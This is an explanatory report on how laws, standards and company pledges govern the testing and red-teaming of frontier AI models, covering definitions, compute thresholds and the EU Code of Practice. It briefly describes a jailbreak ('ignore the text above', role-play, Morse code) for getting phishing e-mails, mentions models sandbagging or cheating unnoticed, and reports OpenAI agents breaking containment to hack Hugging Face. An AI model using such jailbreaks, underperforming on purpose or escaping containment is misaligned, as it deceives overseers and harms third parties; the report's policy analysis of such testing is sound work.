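# How laws, standards and voluntary commitments govern the evaluation and red-teaming of AI models

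## What evaluation and red-teaming are, and how the rules define them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model fail or cause harm. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) usually run both before a release. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves have written rules on which models need this testing, who should do it, how hard the testers should try, and who sees the results. Some of these rules are law, and many are advice or promises. Several can apply to one model at the same time, and they do not all define "red-teaming" the same way.

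### Four ways to test a model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into other people's computers. The cheapest first test is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program scores. The testers might give the model 300 short programs, each with a known security flaw, and count how often it finds the flaw. The answers may be multiple choice, or free text that a second language model grades against a written scoring guide, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Scores are misleading if the questions were in the model's training data. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that scores models on data they were not trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program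 to Benchmark Performance*.

A model may score low because it lacks a skill or because the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the effort to rule out the second explanation, for example by improving the prompts, giving the model tools, or fine-tuning it (further training on a narrow task). Evaluators looking for a model's upper limit may need to adjust their prompts over successive runs until the model refuses less and understands the task better. The International Network advises them to record each change and its effect.

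A red-teamer instead chooses each attempt based on how the last one went. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives a simple example. A chatbot's operator has given it standing instructions, hidden from users, never to write phishing e-mails (messages that trick people into giving up information such as passwords). The attacker asks the chatbot to ignore the text above and write a phishing e-mail anyway. If that fails, the attacker might ask the model to play a character, put the request into Morse code, or hide the forbidden word in a picture. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

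A human uplift study tests whether a model helps people do more than they could without it. Neither of the other tests shows this, because a model may score well by repeating what a search engine would find in a minute. Researchers might give 80 beginners the same hacking exercise, with half using a search engine and half using both a search engine and the model. If 6 of 40 finish in the first group and 14 of 40 in the second, the uplift is 35 per cent minus 15 per cent, or 20 percentage points.

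Safeguards are the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help: refusals the model learned in training, and filters on its inputs and outputs. A safeguard test measures how well they work. Testers could send 1,000 requests the model should refuse, first with the filters off and then with them on, and compare how many get through. The International Network puts safeguard tests and red-teaming in one category, and in practice they overlap. They differ mostly in purpose, since a red team looks for weaknesses nobody knew about, while a safeguard test measures how well a known defence works.

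Another kind, the propensity evaluation, measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as cheating on a task when it could do so unnoticed. An agentic evaluation gives the model tools and a long task to complete. In field testing, researchers watch how people use a system in near-ordinary conditions. NIST (2025) combined field testing with model tests and red-teaming in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, which drew on expert annotators' judgements and the human testers' impressions.

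### The model, the product and the company

People usually use a model through a product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, that adds standing instructions, filters, databases and links to other software. These additions can make the model safer or more dangerous. For example, if a product turns the model's output into queries to a company database, an attacker who can steer the output may be able to run unauthorised operations on the database, even though the model only produces text. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore recommends testing the whole system, even when the model comes from an outside supplier that has tested it well.

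Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls, and that individually safe parts can combine into a vulnerable system. So a test result for the model does not establish whether the product is secure, or vice versa.

An audit examines whether a developer's practices or claims meet stated criteria. Those criteria might come from the developer's own safety framework, its written policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a test shows one. An auditor might ask for the date of every test the framework promised, check that each took place before release, and read the memo in which managers responded to the results, all without testing the model. A company with a dangerous model can therefore pass an audit if its policy was weak and it followed the policy. Some audits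 do include tests of the model. A third-party evaluation is always a test of the model, run by an organisation other than its developer.

### Four kinds of rule and their force

Binding law creates duties that a government can enforce. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. An American executive order is a less durable kind of law, because the next president can cancel it. It binds federal agencies, which can then use powers that Congress has already given them. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence, to make developers of certain large models report their red-team results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

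Official guidance is not legally binding. This category includes the Japanese guide, the International Network's document and most of what NIST publishes on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the notice for a draft on benchmarks, refers to "voluntary adoption". Guidance can still affect legal duties, however. Executive Order 14110 tied the reporting duty to red-team tests that followed NIST guidance, so voluntary guidance would have shaped a mandatory report.

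A technical standard is a specification that a standards body adopts through a formal agreement process, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations should manage AI. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. Because such a standard consists of checkable requirements, an outside body can formally state that a company meets them (certification), and another body can recognise the certifier as competent (accreditation).

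A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise, like those that leading developers made to the White House in 2023, and the main penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a developer can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the AI Act's legal duties for the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

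The instruments of these years include:

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- October 2023: Executive Order 14110; Hiroshima Process code of conduct
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul)
- July 2024: NIST's Generative AI Profile
- August 2024: entry into force of the EU AI Act
- September 2024: first edition of the Japanese red-teaming guide
- January 2025: revocation of Executive Order 14110
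- March 2025: revised edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide
- July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- August 2025: start of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models
- September 2025: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act
- January 2026: NIST's draft on automated benchmarks
- July 2026: the International Network's best practice on automated evaluation

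### The definitions side by side

Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A second sentence added that the work is most often done by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods, and gave examples of what they look for. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* keeps only the first sentence. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) uses similar wording, "a structured testing exercise used to probe an AI system", and classifies red-teaming as a form of structured public feedback, alongside surveys and user studies.

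The EU AI Act uses a different term in Article 55, which requires "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" as part of a wider model evaluation but does not define adversarial testing. Recital 114, which explains the law without adding duties, allows insiders or independent outsiders to do the testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines red-teaming as "an evaluation method to check the effectiveness of response structure and countermeasures" from the attacker's point of view.

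| Text | Object of the test | Adversary | Harms that count | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | An AI system, down to any tool that runs partly on AI | "Most often" a dedicated red team | Harmful or discriminatory output, undesirable behaviour, limitations, misuse | None in the definition; a separate duty to report results to the government |
| NIST glossary | An AI system | Nobody in particular | Flaws and vulnerabilities, without examples | None |
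| NIST profile | An AI model or system | The public, experts, a mix of both, or AI working with people | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory output | No set form; further analysis before managers use the results |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer's staff or independent outsiders | Systemic risks | Documentation of the testing |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | The whole system around a language model | An in-house team or outside firm, independent of the system's managers | Failures of safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency or respect for human rights | Logs, a red-team report, a final report and an improvement plan |

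Without the sentence that NIST left out of its glossary, the definition of red-teaming does not mention an adversary. A structured set of arithmetic questions that exposes a model's weakness at long division would then count as red-teaming, which NIST can hardly have intended.

The American order defined red-teaming as testing of AI systems, but its reporting duty covered models. Until NIST issued guidance, that duty named only four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Testing that found discriminatory answers counted as red-teaming under the definition, but the interim list did not require the company to report those findings.

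In the EU text, systemic risk means harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale, through their reach on the EU market or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A pattern of discriminatory answers from a model with hundreds of millions of users might qualify, but one insulting answer to one user would not.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is far more specific about records than the other texts. The institute wants testers to keep their attack prompts and take screen captures when an attack succeeds. Their report should cover the date, the starting conditions and the route of entry, and for each success the actual prompts and responses, the reason for calling it a success, and whether the system's operator noticed. Because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, the institute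 also wants the team to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how often to repeat each one. The guide is voluntary, whereas the EU rule is binding but covers documentation in a single word.

### A hard case

If an outside security firm, uninvited, uses a script to run 2,000 known jailbreak prompts through a chatbot's public website and counts how many produce forbidden answers, is that red-teaming?

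Under Executive Order 14110, the firm's work counted as red-teaming because it was a structured effort to find flaws using adversarial methods. The developer did not help, but the order's definition said only that red-teaming "often" involves collaboration with developers. The firm's results would probably not have reached the government, because the interim reporting duty required developers to report only tests "that the company has conducted". The work also counts as red-teaming under both NIST texts, most clearly under the glossary.

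Under the Japanese guide, the firm's scripted run only partly counts as red-teaming, and it completes part of the eighth of fifteen steps. The guide's types of red-teaming include black-box testing (testing without inside knowledge of the system) and testing with automated tools. But the Japan AI Safety Institute treats a scripted run as, in many cases, preparation for manual work. A script can only try attacks that someone has prepared, and it shows the risk at the prompt but not what a successful attack would do to the rest of the system.

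On the most natural reading, the firm's uninvited testing does not fulfil anyone's duty under the AI Act. The firm did adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, but it tested a product, filters included, and Article 55 concerns the model. The duty also rests on the developer. If the developer had hired the firm, given it direct access to the model and documented the results, the exercise could have counted towards compliance, since Recital 114 allows for independent external testing.

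*AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines red-teaming differently, as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. The scripted run qualifies because an outsider did it. If the developer's own staff had run the same script, it would not have qualified. Who ran it would have made no difference under NIST's definitions, while a run by staff would have come closer to meeting the European definition. A company that says it has "red-teamed" a model therefore tells the public very little unless it also says who attacked what, with how much access, and in search of which harms.

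### What the word ought to mean

The older meaning of red-teaming is broader than any definition in the table. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, traces the term to military and cybersecurity efforts to uncover problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation later ran Cold War simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red team. After the intelligence failures before the September 2001 attacks, the American military began training officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

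Majumdar and his co-authors criticize AI developers for using red teams to attack models but no longer to question the projects behind them. A traditional red team could ask, before anyone wrote code, whether the problem needed AI, who stood to lose from the project, and what its designers were assuming about users. The researchers want red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, with attacks on the model as one component. They think much of what is now called red-teaming is testing that companies could structure and automate.

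Majumdar and colleagues argue from history and from the nature of complex systems, and they do not present an experiment in which the broader exercise caught failures that the narrow one missed. Their proposal would also be hard to legislate, because an inspector can check that a developer ran adversarial tests and kept the records, but would struggle to check that its managers sincerely doubted their own plan. Their criticism still describes the rules largely correctly. A developer can do everything that Article 55's phrase on adversarial testing requires, or everything in NIST's glossary, without anyone asking whether the model was a good idea. The Japanese guide goes a little further, since it advises the red team to analyse risks from the planning phase and brings in managers to judge the business consequences.

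Sinha and colleagues want to move the term towards cybersecurity. They regard AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, in which a team imitates a realistic attacker against a working system. Attackers may exploit either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them imitates an attacker poorly. As evidence, they cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported preparation before an engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. So complete a gap is hard to dismiss, although published papers may be a poor guide to what professional teams do.

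A merger would give AI testers some established practices: written rules of engagement, models of who the attacker is, and a procedure for telling affected parties about a flaw before making it public. Spring and Bawa go further and treat all AI testing as a subset of software testing. They argue that AI isn't special in being able to injure people or behave unpredictably, and cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s because of a software timing error that was hard to reproduce. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the milder proposal of widening the definition to include theft of a model or of the data it can reach, alongside harmful output.

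Opponents answer that software and AI are fundamentally different. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them, and they fear that cybersecurity's habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues partly agree, because programmers can often repair an ordinary software flaw with a small code change, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Majumdar and colleagues criticise cybersecurity itself, arguing that it had already narrowed red-teaming to a purely adversarial exercise before AI developers took it up.

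Rules of engagement and disclosure procedures suit harms that involve an intruder, such as a stolen model or a leaking database. They work less well when a chatbot worsens a user's distress while working as designed. For harms of that sort, Sinha and colleagues themselves advise red teams to call in psychologists.

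## Which models and developers the rules cover

Most AI models are not subject to any rule on testing. Each rule applies only if the model, its developer or its use meets a certain condition. The most common condition concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

| Rule | Trigger | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption), or designation by the European Commission | Binding since August 2025 |
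| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Binding from January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | Binding since January 2026 |
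| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Binding since August 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Performance on a classified test of cyber abilities | Voluntary for developers |
| Company pledges, the EU Code | The company's decision to join | Voluntary |

### The triggers one by one

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject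 the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, on grounds such as benchmark results or the number of business users. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train, in the wording reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. State officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below this threshold, and a developer cannot exempt a model above it by arguing that the model is harmless. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar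 year is a "large frontier developer" and must, among other things, publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties.

The revenue of a developer's affiliates also counts. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A laboratory with $20 million in sales is therefore "large" if a technology giant controls it, but not if the giant holds a minority stake without control.

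The bill's coverage limits were a political compromise. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments made to meet opposition raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

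New York and Illinois have since adopted the same two numbers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws differ a little in territorial scope, though this hardly matters for a model available across the United States. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's and Illinois's laws set no minimum level of local activity, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

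The federal government uses capability to determine which models are covered. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. A model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking would not. Developers decide for themselves whether to submit a model, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

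South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. The decree also requires that a system use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services set no compute threshold. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop such technology, however powerful, without offering it to that public.

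Voluntary schemes cover only the companies that choose to take part. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the American evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None is from mainland China. A developer that declines to sign the EU's Code is still bound by the AI Act and must show compliance some other way.

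### Counting the operations

A common estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active for each token and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

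For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model is just over the EU line and at about an eighth of the American one. With 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That exceeds both. The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, has the same estimate as the smaller model here.

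The formula omits some of the extra computation that long documents require, as well as the computation used for failed runs, small trial runs and generating artificial training data. Its largest omission today is probably reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well.

By the formula, training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold of 10^26. If the model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning and is trained on all of them, that training adds 9 × 10^24, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. But generating the attempts also takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10^24, which raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Whether the developer has any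 obligations under California's SB 53 for this model therefore depends on whether generating the attempts counts as "training". It probably does, since SB 53 counts computing for reinforcement learning without qualification and the learning cannot happen without the attempts.

### The Claude models below the line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 and that several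 models in its Opus line are below.

Under SB 53, a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. But the company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. If Nesov is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer that can release a new Opus model without a report under the act, even if that model outperforms larger ones from its competitors. A company that reached the same abilities without ever exceeding the threshold would have no duties under these provisions. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models.

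But Kaplan's figure may not match the legal count. SB 53 adds the compute of the original training run to that of every significant change the developer later makes to the model, by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods. For example, a base model might take 7 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning for a spring release adds 1 × 10^25, bringing the total to 8 × 10^25. The company then builds its autumn release from the spring model with another 3 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The autumn model is a frontier model even though no single run crossed the threshold. If two models branch from the same base, each model's total includes the base's compute but not the compute used to change the other model.

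The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the disclosure as covering the compute of a single training run. If Anthropic counted that way, some Claude models may meet the legal definition of a frontier model, and Nesov thinks it likely that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep training older base models. If Anthropic counted all compute since the first run, the models fall outside the definition.

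Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so a Claude model at 8 × 10^25 is well over it, and the Commission could also designate a model below it. Kaplan's disclosure therefore undermines coverage in Europe much less than coverage in the three states.

California has a weak procedure for revising its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, but only the legislature can change the numerical threshold. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

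### Internal, modified, distilled and open models

Anthropic's charts also show three models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, according to 机器之心. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. SB 53 covers frontier models even if they are unreleased. A large frontier developer's framework must address risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The public transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model by making it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use its best model internally for months while reporting the risks only to the emergency office.

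The EU AI Act covers models on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and one of its recitals also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its commercial products might struggle to show that this use is not essential.

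In California, fine-tuning a frontier model does not necessarily make someone a frontier developer. Suppose a university downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^20 more. The result is arguably a frontier model, since the original run counts. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on the model, and the university has used a millionth of that, so on the natural reading the rules don't apply to it. Because the definition includes intended use, a company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day.

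The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold as a fraction instead. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties limited to the modification, if the change takes more than a third of the original's compute. For the 1.2 × 10^25 model above, the threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A modification that removes a model's refusals using little compute will fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

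Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student 3 × 10^25, the student is probably not a frontier model in California, because it had its own original training run and was not made by modifying the teacher. It is over the EU threshold because of its own training. The EU's recitals also count the generation of synthetic data towards the total, but that adds little. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the state has since rewritten the act to follow California's definitions closely.

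Neither California nor the EU exempts the most powerful open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. California counts publishing the weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. The EU excuses open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. The rules are difficult to apply after release, because the original developer keeps its duties but cannot control the copies, and the people who alter those copies usually fall below every compute threshold.

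### Compute, capability, revenue or use

Compute is attractive to legislators because a developer can predict it before a training run begins and count it without testing the model. A compute threshold also exempts the thousands of companies that could never afford such a run. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026 cut it to about a third, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore exempts stronger models every year. Compute is also hard for outsiders to check, and ease of outside checking is one of the criteria in California's own review. McCandlish says people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models took to train.

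A capability trigger is tied directly to the danger and does not become outdated in this way. Its weakness is that someone has to test the model to find out whether the testing rules apply. If the testers do a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, the model scores low and the rules do not cover it, which gives a developer that wants to avoid the rules a reason to test poorly. The developer also does not find out whether the rules apply until it has paid for much of the training, and if the benchmark is classified, as in the American order, it cannot find out on its own.

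Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as an intermediate measure for voluntary limits. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and it is easy to measure and tracks ability better than compute does. Kaplan objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at code and science. A law based only on pretraining loss would therefore leave out reinforcement learning, as 6ND does.

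Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue test spares companies from expensive duties they cannot pay for, but revenue has almost nothing to do with risk. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as "large". California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The test makes sense for deciding how much paperwork a company owes, but much less sense for deciding whether anyone should check if its model can help people make biological weapons.

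China's rules are triggered by use, the most visible of the four triggers because a regulator can open the service and try it. This trigger suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It comes too late for a model that does damage before anyone offers it to the public. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that this happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

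The EU's combination handles these problems best on paper, because the compute threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate models below it or exempt models above it. This depends on officials being willing to designate a model and knowing enough about it to do so. California may take a different approach. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. Those standards would cover models just under the 10^26 threshold. Unless the duties grew with the risk, they would also cover a three-person company that fine-tunes a small open model to sort invoices.

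## What developers must test, and how thoroughly

Lawmakers have imposed testing on AI developers in three main ways. In the European Union, a short legal provision requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models, and a long code explains how. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish them and follow them. China's national standard sets fixed numbers of test questions and a pass mark.

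The European rules go into detail about how thoroughly a developer must test, but they let the developer decide which results are acceptable. The American laws leave both matters largely to the developer. The Chinese standard specifies both the testing and the acceptable results, but its tests grade a chatbot's answers and do not measure what the model could help someone do.

### Article 55 and the Code

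Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. Under Recital 114, developers should evaluate a model in particular before it first reaches the market. Article 55 does not specify a test, a sample size or a level of danger. Europe has no agreed technical standards for these tests yet, so most developers rely on the Code.

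The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which independent experts drafted, contains ten commitments. It states that following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. During development it runs light tests, often automated ones, at points it has chosen in advance. Before release it must carry out a full assessment, which begins with a list of risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

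- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause or more destructive
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

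The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and child sexual abuse material. For each risk on its list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and uses this to design its evaluations. The Code suggests benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and other methods, but does not require any particular one. It does require some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, so a fixed list of benchmarks is not enough. The developer uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities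 and costs in euros.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company's upper tier for cyber offence begins at 40 successes on 100 simulated attacks, with a margin of 10. A model that scores 34 counts as having reached the tier. If the company's safeguards are not good enough for that tier, it must strengthen them or hold the model back, and then assess it again. It may proceed only once it finds the risk acceptable.

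But the company chose the 40 and the 10, and the Code would not have prevented it from proposing 70. It has to justify both numbers in documents that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can read.

Developers can also skip outside evaluation for a given risk if a new model scores no higher than an older "safe reference model" on light benchmarks and they foresee no new way for it to cause harm. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full process, provided the developer knows its characteristics well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exemption spares developers repeated work on minor models, but it is of little use for a model that advances the frontier, since such a model almost by definition scores higher than its predecessors.

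### How hard a signatory must try

The Code's third appendix sets quality standards for the tests in the full assessment. Results must be accurate within the test, a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. The Code's examples of good practice include using large samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data.

The appendix is strictest about elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. Testers must do this at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the developer's own scenarios. They must also test the model the way customers are likely to use it, including with any tools. For example, if a scenario involves a gang with two good programmers, having an employee type plain questions into a chat window does not meet the requirement.

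Even the number of attempts can change the conclusion. If a model succeeds at a task on 20 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

So the same model scores 20 or 67 per cent depending on the scoring rule. For hacking, the higher figure often reflects the danger better, because an attacker can usually see at once whether an intrusion worked and try again if it failed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' elicitation practices against this appendix. The practices it recorded include flexible limits on how long a model can work in cyber tests and five-attempt scores in CBRN tests.

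Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The Code suggests the same methods for this as for drawing out a model's abilities in general, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and tools, and more computation while the model works on a task.

The more a developer's decision relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. A developer that argues its model lacks a dangerous capability can test them lightly. If it argues instead that the safeguards keep people from using that capability, it must try to defeat them, including with jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes refusals. It must also consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken later.

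The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. Testers can show this expertise with a PhD, a well-known test they designed or three years of relevant work. The team should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's internal signals and written reasoning. The Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also calls for enough engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the model's score. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

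On paper, these are the most thorough testing requirements of the three systems. Their weakness is that much depends on the words "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art". The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what developers of these models accept as best. If all the leading companies test poorly for manipulation, an official has little in the Code to measure them against.

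### Signatures and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were not on the list. Meta said the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path on AI (Euronews, 2025).

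Developers that do not sign the Code avoid its procedures, such as the 20 days, but must still demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A non-signatory such as Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods reflect the state of the art, without an agreed checklist. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

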